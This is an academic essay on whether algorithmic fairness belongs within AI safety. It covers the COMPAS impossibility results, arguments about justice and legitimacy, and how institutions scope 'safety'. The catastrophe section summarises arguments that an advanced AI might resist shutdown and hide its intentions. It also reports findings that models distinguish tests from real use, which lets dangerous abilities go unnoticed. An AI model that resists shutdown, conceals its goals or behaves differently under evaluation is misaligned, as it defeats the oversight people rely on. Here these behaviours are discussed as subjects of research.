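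Distributional shift is the closest match. Amodei and colleagues wanted a model to perform well on unfamiliar data and to detect when it was performing badly. They worried that a model might make a wrong diagnosis with such high confidence that no human would check it. One experiment they proposed, building a speech recogniser that reliably estimates its own accuracy on noisy and accented speech, could also have come from a fairness researcher.

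Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, compared three of the problems with real cases. For safe exploration, they looked at the Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The car's software did not identify a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk, and the operator was looking at a phone. US crash investigators blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture", since managers could review operators' behavior but rarely did. People on the street carried part of the risk while the company gathered data for its product.

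Their example for scalable oversight was IBM's Watson, on which a Texas cancer centre spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law prevented Watson from using patient records, so it relied on guidelines and published studies. When a new drug changed the treatment of lung cancer, doctors revised their guidelines. But the drug's trial results covered 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer, and four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations. Small groups of patients face a similar difficulty, because a system that learns from large numbers of cases gives little weight to a few, even important ones.

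Raji and Dobbe's example of side effects is a lawsuit against Netflix over the exposure of subscribers' viewing records in a contest to improve its recommendations. They argue from it that the people who control a system may knowingly put their own interests before other people's. This is a serious problem for fitting fairness into the 2016 agenda. Amodei and colleagues define an accident as a departure from what the designer intended, which excludes the case of an employer who discriminates on purpose and gets the intended result. Varshney and Alemzadeh's definition covers that case because it depends on the harm, regardless of intent.

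### Systems that do not work

A different argument for putting safety first is that many systems fail at their basic task. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) criticises researchers and policymakers for assuming that AI products work and then debating whether they are ethical. Michigan's MIDAS system, for example, falsely accused more than 20,000 people of unemployment benefit fraud. One of them, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him.

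"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" draws its categories of failure from 283 incidents between 2012 and 2021. Some systems attempt impossible tasks, such as detecting criminality in a face. Others fail because of poor engineering. Idaho, for example, built a formula to set limits on Medicaid support for people with disabilities after discarding two-thirds of its records because they contained errors or made no sense. Some systems break down in conditions their designers did not plan for, and some sellers claim abilities their products lack. The researchers selected these incidents because something had gone wrong, so the incidents cannot show how often AI products fail.

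In Britain, a testing company used voice recognition to find people who had paid someone else to take their English exam. It classed 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable. The Home Office began cancelling visas, although it lacked the expertise to check the results. About 12,500 people appealed and 3,600 won. Experts' estimates of the error rate ranged from 1% to 30%. It would have made more sense to establish that rate before comparing the errors by race or sex.

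Raji and colleagues think fairness research often wrongly presumes that the original model was useful, because it looks for a compromise between accuracy and fairness. Auditors check whether hiring tools meet the four-fifths rule but rarely ask whether the tools can identify good employees. A tool that picked applicants at random would usually pass such an audit if there were enough applicants. New York's transit authority ran a facial recognition pilot with a reported error rate of 100%, which would mean that the error rate was the same for every group even though the system didn't work.

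Treating these failures as a safety problem has a practical advantage, because governments already regulate defective products. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a misleading claim about a product without proving that the seller meant to deceive. Some researchers would go further and refuse certain systems altogether. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) argues for refusing AI that attempts impossible tasks, and cites a broader conclusion that using models to predict individuals' futures for decision-making is "presumptively illegitimate".

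Testing whether a system works already involves fairness, because the test has to specify for whom it works. The hospital's model catches 90% of urgent patients in group A and 80% in group B. If the hospital had decided that a useful model must catch at least 85%, the model would work for group A but not for group B. Checking only the overall rate of 89.5% would miss this, because that rate is above the threshold.

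### How severe a harm has to be

The weakest part of Varshney and Alemzadeh's account is the severity threshold in its definition of harm. They decide that an algorithm showing someone an advertisement for a lower-paying job is not a safety issue, because the damage is too delayed and hypothetical. The same reasoning could exclude a demeaning photo caption, or a small disadvantage that a system repeats millions of times. If the damage falls below the threshold, developers need only reduce the average loss from errors, and can ignore uncertainty about groups with little data.

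One possible reply is to add the small losses together. Varshney and Alemzadeh allow for this by counting losses from sets of events as well as from single events. But adding them up brings back the problem of group size. Suppose a biased advertising system costs each person in a group $1, and a loss must exceed $1,000 to count as a harm. The total loss would then count as a harm for a group of 9,500 people but not for a group of 500, although each member loses the same amount.

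It might be better to add up the harms to one person over time. If many systems treat someone slightly worse, in job advertisements, speech recognition and online moderation, the total could be a serious loss. Varshney classed speech transcription as low-stakes in 2016, but Silva and Oduro now list speech recognition among the areas with documented, cumulative harms to Black communities. However, each developer may have caused too little of the total to cross the threshold.

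Another reply is that society can set the threshold wherever it likes. Varshney and Alemzadeh observe that the public accepts hundreds of thousands of deaths a year on the roads but only tens in commercial aviation, so even physical safety depends partly on attitudes. The chipmaker NVIDIA's safety framework bases its threshold on the law and the number of people affected, and refers "unlawful discrimination at scale" to an independent ethics committee. That would cover many small harms, but only while the law forbids them. Silva and Oduro suspect that severity is not the real criterion, and argue that whether a harm counts as a catastrophe depends on who suffers it. Their survey of papers did not measure the severity of the harms, so it cannot show whether they are right.

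Harding and Kirk-Giannini avoid the problem by having no threshold. They count representational harms, such as insulting or stereotyped portrayals of a group, and would rank projects by how much harm each could prevent. This seems the best reply for anyone who wants a single framework, but it requires a way to compare an insult with an injury, and they do not provide one. They also accept limits to what the framework covers. Safety research, as they describe it, assumes that an outcome is harmful and measurable, but fairness disputes are often about those two points. They place questions of power and legitimacy outside AI safety, and say that accountability is mainly about justice for people harmed by AI.

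## The view that fairness is owed as justice and is not harm prevention

Some philosophers and legal scholars hold that fair treatment is owed as a matter of justice. They accept that unfair treatment often does harm, but deny that the harm is what makes it wrong. In their view, a defendant is owed a fair trial even if an unfair one would end in the same verdict, and a patient or job applicant is likewise owed fair treatment by people who use a model to judge them. If this is right, an organisation could prevent every harm it can measure and still treat people unfairly.

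### Comparing one person with another

A doctor can judge how badly a missed flag hurt a patient in group B of the hospital example without knowing anything about group A, but a complaint of unfairness usually depends on comparing the groups. Suppose the model missed 76 of A's 380 urgent patients instead of 38, so that both groups had a miss rate of 20%. The four patients it misses in B would be as badly off as before, but they could no longer complain that the model worked better for A. Few people would want the hospital to close the gap this way, which philosophers call levelling down, because the model would miss 80 patients instead of 42. Still, the inequality would disappear while the harm almost doubled, so inequality and total harm are different things.

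Safety engineers can add a comparison between groups to their mathematics, as Varshney and Alemzadeh did when they limited the ratio of harms to 5/4. But someone who cares only about total harm has no reason to adopt such a limit. Justifying it requires a belief about what the groups owe each other, or what the hospital owes them.

Justice also involves more than how people are treated relative to one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* covers non-comparative complaints too, whether or not "fairness" is the right word for them. Green and Hu (2018) warn in *The Myth in the Methodology* that statistics about groups can distract researchers from what people are owed regardless of how others fare. Patients in both groups are owed competent care, and they would not be receiving it if the miss rates were equal but high.

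### Wrongs without a measurable loss

A US employer who fires a woman because of her sex breaks the law. Firing her for another reason is generally legal, although she loses the same job and wages. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar case to argue that discrimination law is mainly about procedure, whereas the mathematical definitions of fairness are mainly about outcomes. Now suppose a prejudiced employer throws away a woman's application unread, and she lacked a licence that the job required. A fair employer would also have rejected her, so she lost nothing because of the prejudice, yet she seems to have been wronged.

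Ferrara describes a similar case inside a model, which could count one feature in a group's favour and another against it, so that the effects cancel out and the average outcomes are equal. To test for this, Ferrara calculates how much each feature contributed to each decision, then trains a second model to guess people's group from those contributions alone. If it guesses better than chance, the first model is treating the groups differently. However, some individuals in the group may have only the feature that counts against them, so this is not a pure case of wrong without loss.

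*Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) looks for the wrong in the evidence that an algorithm uses. It contrasts a predictive policing algorithm that relies on past crime records with one that processes video of offences as they happen. Many people would find the first more troubling, but equal error rates do not explain why, and neither does the influence of race, which can affect the output of both. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman has argued that relying on evidence that reflects past injustice compounds the original wrong, but this objection applies to the video too. The paper proposes asking whether the evidence would still be informative in a world without the injustice. A recording of an offence would still be informative, but past crime records might not be.

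Defenders of the safety view could widen "harm" to include being judged for a bad reason, which would make discrimination harmful by definition. But researchers would then have to decide which reasons are unjust before they could count any harms, so their count would depend on a theory of justice.

### Who may decide

The philosopher Seth Lazar argues in *Automatic Authorities* (2024) that when some people use AI to exercise power over others, this raises objections based on individual freedom, social equality and collective self-determination, even if the results are good. Good results may outweigh these objections but cannot fully answer them. The objections are fully answered only if the power serves justified ends, follows proper procedures and is held by people with the authority to use it. Lazar calls these the "what", "how" and "who" standards.

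Contact tracing during the COVID-19 pandemic shows how a decision can fail the "who" standard even if the decision itself is right. Tracing apps needed Google and Apple's Bluetooth system in order to work well. The two companies chose a decentralised design, which protected privacy but could not supplement human contact tracing. Lazar leaves open whether they struck the right balance, but objects that the public health authorities of democracies should have made the decision.

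In the lecture *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), Lazar argues that weighing costs and benefits is not enough to justify the power to govern people. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* (2022), Lazar also argues that reasonably competent members of a community must be able to find out whether those in power are acting legitimately and with proper authority. Suppose the company that sold the hospital its model also chose the score at which a patient counts as urgent. A low miss rate would be evidence that the company chose well, but would not give the company the authority to decide which patients wait.

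Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that power and legitimacy, along with some work on transparency, lie outside AI safety. For example, telling rejected applicants what would have changed the decision can help them understand or challenge it, even if it prevents no future harm. Most fairness research still counts as safety research on their view, because they allow a project to belong to more than one field. But their concession means that a hospital could pass every safety test and still have an unanswered complaint against it.

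### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS, a tool developed by Northpointe to predict reoffending, scored defendants from 1 to 10. It led to a public argument in which both sides could be right about the numbers. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* examines scores from 2013 and 2014 in Broward County, Florida, where officials used them mainly to decide whether to release people before trial. The analysis matches the scores to criminal records, counts most new arrests within two years as reoffending, and treats any score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

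| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, scored low | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, scored higher | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, scored low | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, scored higher | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 44.85% | 23.45% |
| False negative rate | 27.99% | 47.72% |
| Share of higher scorers who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to receive a higher score (a false positive). Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely to receive a low score (a false negative). ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

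Northpointe replied that a higher score meant about the same thing for both races, as the last row of the table suggests. A judge who sees a score wants to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend, and would be misled if the same score implied a different likelihood for each race. ProPublica responded that the tool looks very different to defendants, especially those it wrongly classified as future criminals. A defendant who will not reoffend wants to know how likely the tool is to predict that they will.

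*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in how the journalists built their dataset had inflated the overall reoffending rate to 45.1%. The corrected rate is 36.2%. The correction also changes the last row of the table, but it has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. Arrest is an imperfect proxy for reoffending, since police do not catch everyone who commits a crime and may watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others.

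Better data could correct any of these figures but could not settle whether the tool failed because its false positive rates differed between groups, or would have failed only if its scores had meant different things for different groups. That is a moral choice, and Northpointe had made it for many courts at once. Lazar points out that no individual could previously have influenced bail decisions across several jurisdictions except through the proper legal and legislative processes.

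### Why the two measures conflict

Northpointe could not have satisfied both sides by adjusting the tool's cutoff. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed this with an equation that links four quantities for any group:

- p is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of people labelled high-risk who reoffend.
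- FNR is the false negative rate.
- FPR is the false positive rate.

In a group of N people, Np reoffend, and the tool correctly labels Np × (1 − FNR) of them high-risk. These people make up a share PPV of everyone with that label, so for each of them there are (1 − PPV)/PPV people whom the tool labelled wrongly. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by the N(1 − p) people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

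FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If a tool has the same positive predictive value and false negative rate in two groups with different base rates, its false positive rate must also differ between them. Take two invented groups, C and D, of 1,000 people each, in which 50% and 20% reoffend. In both groups, the tool catches 60% of reoffenders, and 60% of the people it labels high-risk reoffend.

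| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly labelled high-risk | 300 | 120 |
| Wrongly labelled high-risk | 200 | 80 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 10% |

If the tool lowered C's false positive rate to 10% and its label stayed right 60% of the time, it would catch only 15% of C's reoffenders. To keep catching 60% of them, it would have to become more accurate for C, and its label would then be right about 86% of the time in C but 60% in D. In ProPublica's Broward County data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so equal predictive values guaranteed that the two groups would have different false positive rates or different false negative rates.

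In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities, without any cutoff. They set three conditions. The first, calibration within groups, requires that 30% of the people in each group who score 30% reoffend, and likewise for every other score. The other two require both groups to have the same average score among people who reoffend, and the same average score among people who do not.

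The reason these conditions conflict is fairly simple. Let y be the average score of people who reoffend and x the average score of those who do not. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its base rate, so py + (1 − p)x = p. Rearranging this gives:

(1 − p)x = p(1 − y)

If x and y are the same in both groups but p differs, the equation can hold for both groups only when x = 0 and y = 1, meaning prediction is perfect. The other exception is equal base rates. A tool can then meet all three conditions by giving everyone the same score, though such a score would be of little use. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a tool can approximately meet the conditions only when prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. Their theorem applies to human judges as well as algorithms.

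This result does not excuse the hospital. Both of its groups have a base rate of 4%, so the theorem does not require it to miss twice as large a share of group B.

Philosophers disagree about whether the conflict is between two kinds of fairness. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. If Long is right, Northpointe gave up something fairness did not require. Green and Hu object to the phrase "impossibility of fairness" because the mathematicians proved that a perfect balance of three statistics is impossible, not that fairness is. They worry that developers will conclude that every choice is equally legitimate, when the proofs show only that there are no easy answers.

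### What formal measures leave out

Green and Hu also attribute the higher recorded rate of reoffending among Black Americans to a long history of discrimination, including segregation and underfunded services. Using an accurate score would then punish people for having lived under those conditions. In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green (2021) traces the conflict between fairness measures to the habit of analysing decisions in isolation. A wider analysis would include options beyond choosing which error rate to equalise, such as making the consequences of a high score less severe for the defendant or spending money to address the causes of reoffending.

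Statistical measures compare only the groups that someone has named. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025) gives the example of a company that asks everyone in a certain group for a €1,000 deposit because 5% of its past customers in that group left without paying their debts. The other 95% have to pay the deposit because of what strangers did. If the group doesn't match any race, sex or religion, a check on those traits would find nothing, but the practice could still be unfair.

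Selbst and colleagues describe five "traps" for researchers who consider a model separately from the people and institutions around it. In the *framing trap*, researchers test only the model for fairness, although the whole system needs to be fair. A risk tool may come with a guarantee that the gap between races stays below some limit, but if judges depart from its recommendations more often for some defendants than others, the guarantee may not hold for the judges' decisions. The *portability trap* is moving a tool to a setting it was not designed for. They compare this to French light bulbs and generators that failed in West Africa, whose engineers had not considered how villages would share and pay for electricity.

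Researchers fall into the *formalism trap* when they treat a mathematical definition as the full meaning of fairness. The four-fifths rule, for example, is only the first step in a US disparate impact case. The employer can then argue that the test was related to the job, and the worker can reply that an equally effective test would have excluded fewer people. The context also determines which errors matter most. An employer loses a little time by interviewing an unsuitable applicant, whereas a defendant wrongly labelled high-risk may stay in jail.

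The *ripple effect trap* is to overlook how a new tool can change the way people think about their work. Judges pass sentences for several reasons, including deterrence, rehabilitation and just punishment, but a risk score measures only the danger of reoffending. Green and Hu fear that judges will give more weight to preventing reoffending, and so change sentencing policy without public debate. The *solutionism trap* is to assume that the answer must involve technology. If defendants miss court dates mainly because they are poor, paying their bus fares might achieve more than predicting who will fail to appear.

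Safety engineers could accept most of this, since their hazard analyses already include operators and surroundings as well as machines. The formalism trap is harder for them to address. Selbst and colleagues argue that communities are entitled to contest and change what counts as discrimination, and that anyone who fixes one definition in code takes a side without a transparent process.

### Judgements that safety also requires

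Safety, like fairness, is partly a moral question, because someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a future reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as costly as a false alarm. ProPublica's table for all defendants has 1,282 false alarms and 1,216 misses. Counting each false alarm as 1 and each miss as 2.6 gives a total of about 4,444. If a court treated every defendant as high-risk, there would be 3,963 false alarms and no misses, so the total would fall to 3,963 and the error rates would be identical for every race.

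Neither the total cost nor the comparison of error rates gives this court a reason to stop. The natural objection is that people who will not commit a crime have a claim against being treated as if they would. This objection is about justice, and it applies to a safety policy as much as to a fairness measure.

Safety decisions also distribute risk. Officials who approve a chemical plant decide which neighbourhood will be next to it, and pedestrians in Tempe never agreed to share the road with Uber's unfinished test car. These examples suggest that safety needs principles of justice too. That links safety more closely to fairness, but it gives little support to the idea that fairness is a kind of harm prevention.

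### Evidence for a claim of injustice

People who think a system is unjust still usually need evidence about its outcomes, if only because prejudice and carelessness are hard to observe directly. Hellman (2020) argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* that groups should have similar ratios of false positives to false negatives. She treats an unequal ratio as an important reason to suspect unfairness, but not as unfair in itself. In ProPublica's data, there are about 1.5 false positives for every false negative among Black defendants and about 0.76 among white defendants. By Hellman's standard, this difference justifies an investigation but does not establish that the system is unfair.

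The effect of an error also depends on how people use the score. Chouldechova analyses a simple policy that gives low-risk defendants the minimum sentence and high-risk defendants the maximum. If those sentences were 12 and 24 months, ProPublica's false positive rates would mean that Black defendants who were not going to reoffend served about 2.6 months longer, on average, than similar white defendants. But some programmes use risk scores to decide who gets extra help, and in those a false positive may benefit the person.

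Some standards of justice are about how well a model performs. *Evidence Without Injustice* discusses one under which a model is just only if its performance for disadvantaged groups cannot improve without a disproportionate decline for advantaged groups. To apply this standard, the hospital would have to try other models and compare their misses in both groups.

The result of any such test depends on the cases in it. In *Measuring and signing fairness as performance under multiple stakeholder distributions*, Lopez-Paz, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022) want people to answer every claim of fairness with the question "Fair under what examples, and collected by whom?" They note that a court could equalise its predictions across groups by tossing a coin for each defendant, and that a tool might pass in Broward County but fail in Idaho. They propose that activists, journalists and other interested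 people assemble their own sets of test cases, so that the developer does not control all the evidence.

Complaints about legitimacy need a different kind of evidence. If the hospital's supplier chose the urgency cutoff and the hospital has no right to change it, the contract will show this better than any table of miss rates.

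## The view that safety should mean preventing catastrophe

Some researchers, companies and governments use "AI safety" to mean preventing disasters, such as a biological attack planned with AI's help or the loss of human control over AI systems. They would leave the hospital's missed patients to other specialists. They can still think bias is a serious problem, but they argue that it needs different methods and experts, and that if one field were responsible for every harm, its researchers would have no way of deciding what to work on first.

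### Why catastrophe might need its own field

A hospital whose model misses 42 urgent patients in a month can count them, change the model and count again the next month. The mistakes may be terrible for those patients, but the hospital can learn from them. Nobody could learn this way from a mistake that killed everyone, so researchers have to work out beforehand how it might happen, with no earlier cases to study.

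*On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) describes AI safety as a field focused mainly on existential risk, meaning extreme danger to humanity as a whole. Häggström, a mathematician, argues that people could build machines far better than humans at the kinds of thinking needed to take over the world, possibly within years. Such a machine might have goals that conflict with human welfare, because almost any final goal is compatible with high intelligence. Whatever its goal, it would have reasons to acquire resources, to resist being switched off and, while it was still weak, to hide its intentions.

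Häggström accepts that this is not a proof. The AI ethicist Meredith Whittaker has dismissed it as a "ghost story". *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey of machine learning researchers in which the median respondent gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to outcomes such as human extinction. Even a much lower probability would justify a good deal of research.

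The possibility of deception also makes test results harder to trust. Someone who compares the hospital's two miss rates can usually assume that the model treats test patients like real ones. But Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found that AI models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. Researchers have responded with methods such as monitoring a model's internal computations for signs of deception. Many developers have also adopted "if-then" commitments, which require them, for example, to add specified safeguards if a model is found to be able to help beginners make biological weapons.

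The argument about priorities is a reply to Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who expect a broad safety field to put catastrophes first whenever that would prevent the most harm. That ranking depends on estimates of harm, which are least reliable for events that have never happened. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for proof may leave society unprotected. A committee that has to choose between reducing a documented 20% miss rate and preventing a disaster nobody has seen may well work on the miss rate every time, whereas a separate field gives disaster prevention its own budget.

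The public is also hard to interest in catastrophe. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group, and risks to jobs and children were the most effective. Some critics want catastrophe to get even less attention. In 2023 the editors of Nature urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar* replies that the bigger the possible disaster, the less evidence people should need before they discuss it seriously.

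These are good reasons to give catastrophe prevention its own specialists, methods and money, but weaker reasons to reserve the word "safety" for it. Fire safety and food safety share the word and still have separate inspectors. The word matters more when an institution uses it to decide which harms it is responsible for.

### How institutions have drawn the line

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023. According to The Independent, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said it would explore all the risks, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. On 14 February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, stated that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It also quoted the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, as saying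 that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, as saying that it had focused on security from the start. If Hogarth was right, the institute never gave bias the attention Sunak had promised. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI and data on society, was among the critics in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

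Ten days later, in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) defended the change as a division of labour. He wrote that his department was already working on bias through its work on AI assurance and its Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination, while the institute would study the most serious risks, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

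Fraud and child sexual abuse are serious crimes, but they are not catastrophes in Häggström's sense. The British boundary depends on whether a harm involves crime or national security, not on whether it is huge or irreversible. The arguments for a separate field of catastrophe can't justify this boundary, because they give no reason to include fraud but exclude a system like Michigan's, which falsely accused people of fraud. The AI Security Institute is now part of the Cabinet Office, and its stated mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of "the risks posed by advanced AI", which could include bias.

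The International AI Safety Reports are evidence reviews that governments requested at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) listed biased outputs among the harms already well established, and noted new evidence of subtler forms of discrimination. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) points out that the report classed bias as a risk from malfunctions, along with unreliability and loss of control.

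In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm. They concentrated on "emerging risks", which arise from the most advanced abilities of AI, because a careful review is especially useful where uncertainty is high. They wanted to complement work on broader concerns, including work by a United Nations scientific panel. The panel's preliminary report came out on 1 July 2026 (cited in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, 2026). The 2026 edition still covers more than catastrophe, with chapters on jobs and human autonomy.

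Companies define what safety covers in their safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. Bengio and colleagues compare the frameworks of 12 developers, mostly 2025 versions. OpenAI's, for example, covers biological and chemical dangers, cyber-attacks and AI that improves itself. At the highest level of risk, OpenAI commits to halting development until it has adequate safeguards. Ten of the 12 frameworks do not list discrimination.

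The two exceptions are NVIDIA's and Cohere's. NVIDIA scores a model's risk from 1 to 5. A score of 4 requires a senior manager's approval, and a score of 5 requires an independent committee's. Cohere includes illegal discrimination among the harms that can come from ordinary use. It rates each harm's likelihood and severity from low to very high, but the comparison gives no level that triggers a particular response. On this evidence, only NVIDIA has a true threshold for discrimination.

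The other ten companies may deal with discrimination elsewhere. Microsoft's framework, for instance, requires even low-risk models to comply with its separate Responsible AI programme. But the companies' promises to delay or stop a model are in their safety frameworks, and at most companies discrimination cannot trigger them.

### Three measurements of the split

Three studies have measured how far research on safety has separated from research on ethics, the field in which most fairness research appears. Roytburg and Miller studied which researchers work together. They used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 papers about safety or ethics among 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Only 609 of the 6,442 contained both safety and ethics keywords. They then built a network of the 4,564 researchers who had written at least two of the 6,442 papers.

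The overall share of collaborations within one field, 83.1%, is higher than the share for safety researchers (73.5%) or ethics researchers (68.2%). That seems odd, but the figures are consistent if each collaboration across the divide counts against both fields. For every 100 collaborations between two safety researchers, there would be about 77 between two ethics researchers and 36 between the fields:

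(100 + 77) / (100 + 77 + 36) ≈ 83%

If researchers had ignored field when choosing collaborators, the result would have been about 50%, so the separation is real. However, the calculation allows only two groups, and Roytburg and Miller classed 51% of the researchers as mixed. They seem to have left these people out or assigned them to one side, and either choice could make the divide look sharper than it is.

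Roytburg and Miller's finding that a few people connect the two fields is weaker. The best-connected 5% of researchers lay on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics, but the figure was still 86.4% when they shuffled the field labels at random. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few people having very many co-authors, and would exist without any split between the fields. The study also measured only co-authorship, so it cannot show whether researchers read and use the other field's work.

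In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared what AI ethics and AI safety researchers study. They collected 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers from an earlier review and from laboratories and researchers known for safety work. One of the pair read the titles and abstracts and assigned each paper up to three kinds of risk.

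They found seven kinds of risk that both ethics and safety researchers study, including models that nobody can explain, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, malicious use and distribution shift, where a model meets data unlike the data it learned from. The two fields often study these risks for different reasons. Ethics researchers tend to want explanations so that people can hold someone accountable after a failure, while safety researchers tend to want them to prevent the failure. Ethics researchers commonly involve the people affected in their studies, but safety researchers almost never do.

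Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also used a language model to turn each abstract into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measured how similar the lists were. The two fields' abstracts have become more similar over time, mainly because those of safety papers have moved closer to the average ethics abstract. The fields may be converging, but they warn that AI writing tools could also be making all abstracts sound alike. Only one person classified the papers. The two collections also came from different kinds of sources, so some of the differences between them may reflect how ethics conferences and safety laboratories choose and present their work.

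The third study, Silva and Oduro's November 2026 survey of 69,290 papers, found that safety papers outnumbered ethics papers for the first time in 2025, by 1,282 to 1,213. Silva and Oduro checked the sorting by running a second language model on a sample. Its labels agreed with 98% of the decisions about whether a paper belonged to either field, but the two models' labels agreed less well on how central safety or ethics was to a paper.

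Silva and Oduro deliberately used a narrow definition of safety because it governs company frameworks. Under that definition, most research on bias counts as ethics. They acknowledge that the finding that race research counts as ethics is therefore "partly true by construction", and say their argument does not depend on it.

Instead they offer three measures that they consider independent of the labels. The first is where the research appears. Three ethics conferences published only 2.5% of all the papers but 55% of the 254 that focus on race. The second is the vocabulary of the abstracts, which almost never describe racial harm in safety terms. These two measures support a real separation. The third, how rarely safety papers mention race, is less independent than they suggest, because it depends on how the model sorted papers on bias. Their finding that 11% of safety papers mention harm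 to people, compared with 78% of ethics papers, has a similar problem, because their rules did not count a paper that mentioned only catastrophic risk as mentioning harm to people.

Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers in the study were mainly about controlling AI systems, deceptive AI, tests for dangerous abilities or biological risk, a result that is awkward for people who define safety as preventing catastrophe. Almost three quarters were about interpreting models, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave as intended. That work may help to prevent disasters, but much of it would be just as useful for preventing ordinary harms. The study left out journals, workshops and company reports, where more of the research on catastrophe may appear.

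### Whose harm counts

Silva and Oduro mainly argue that defining safety narrowly means deciding whose suffering matters. They draw on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argues that modern Western thought treats one kind of person, the white, bourgeois man, as if he represented all humanity. In their view, harms that would affect him count as catastrophes, while harms that Black people already suffer count as "bias".

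Silva and Oduro give two examples of the attitude they object to. In 2023 an interviewer asked Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, about dangers such as biometric surveillance. Tegmark replied that once everyone is extinct, other issues cease to matter. The same year, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told Rolling Stone that he thought bias and discrimination were a less serious threat to humanity than machines replacing humans as the "apex intelligence". Silva and Oduro end the quotation there, but Hinton added in the same sentence that bias and discrimination "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently". Häggström quotes the rest of the sentence and criticises other writers for leaving it out.

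Extinction would kill people of every race, so someone can prioritise preventing it without valuing anyone less. This answers the charge against individuals like Hinton. It is a weaker defence of the institutions, because extinction risk does not determine what they study. The British institute studies fraud but not bias, so it is fair to ask why it gives victims of fraud higher priority. The reason need not be race, because governments have long had police forces and security services, and an institute that works with them will naturally take on their problems.

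Kyle gives the better defence of a narrow scope, which is that someone else is dealing with bias. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call this kind of arrangement "compartmentalized coexistence", and warn that problems belonging to both fields can be neglected. The toxic-language filters that harm speakers of African American English are one such problem. The defence also fails if the other body cuts back its work, as the US health department did when it dropped disparate impact under Title VI.

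### Whether the two concerns compete for attention

Many people on both sides assume that attention to one concern comes at the expense of the other. Critics of the narrow view say that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, and its defenders fear that present harms will crowd out catastrophe. Häggström replies that this holds only if the total amount of attention is fixed:

change for ethics = change in the total − change for safety

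Suppose newspapers print 100 articles a month about AI safety and AI ethics, 50 on each, and the number about safety rises to 80. If the total stays at 100, the number about ethics falls to 20. If new interest in AI raises the total to 140, the number about ethics rises to 60.

In the published version of the essay, Häggström (2026) concludes that the perceived conflict rests mostly on misunderstandings. He thinks the two fields should unite against "accelerationists", who see excessive caution and regulation as the greatest danger. He also says that demands for the other side to be quiet come overwhelmingly from ethicists. He bases this on his impression of the literature rather than a count, and says his own sympathies are mostly with safety.

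Häggström cites two early studies. Erich Grunewald examined several measures of attention and funding after two open letters in spring 2023 warned of the dangers of advanced AI, and found that AI ethics gained during the rest of the year. The release of GPT-4 that spring could have caused much of the increase. In a small survey summarised by AI Safety Fundamentals, Friedrich found that students who had first read about AI safety showed more support for work on AI ethics.

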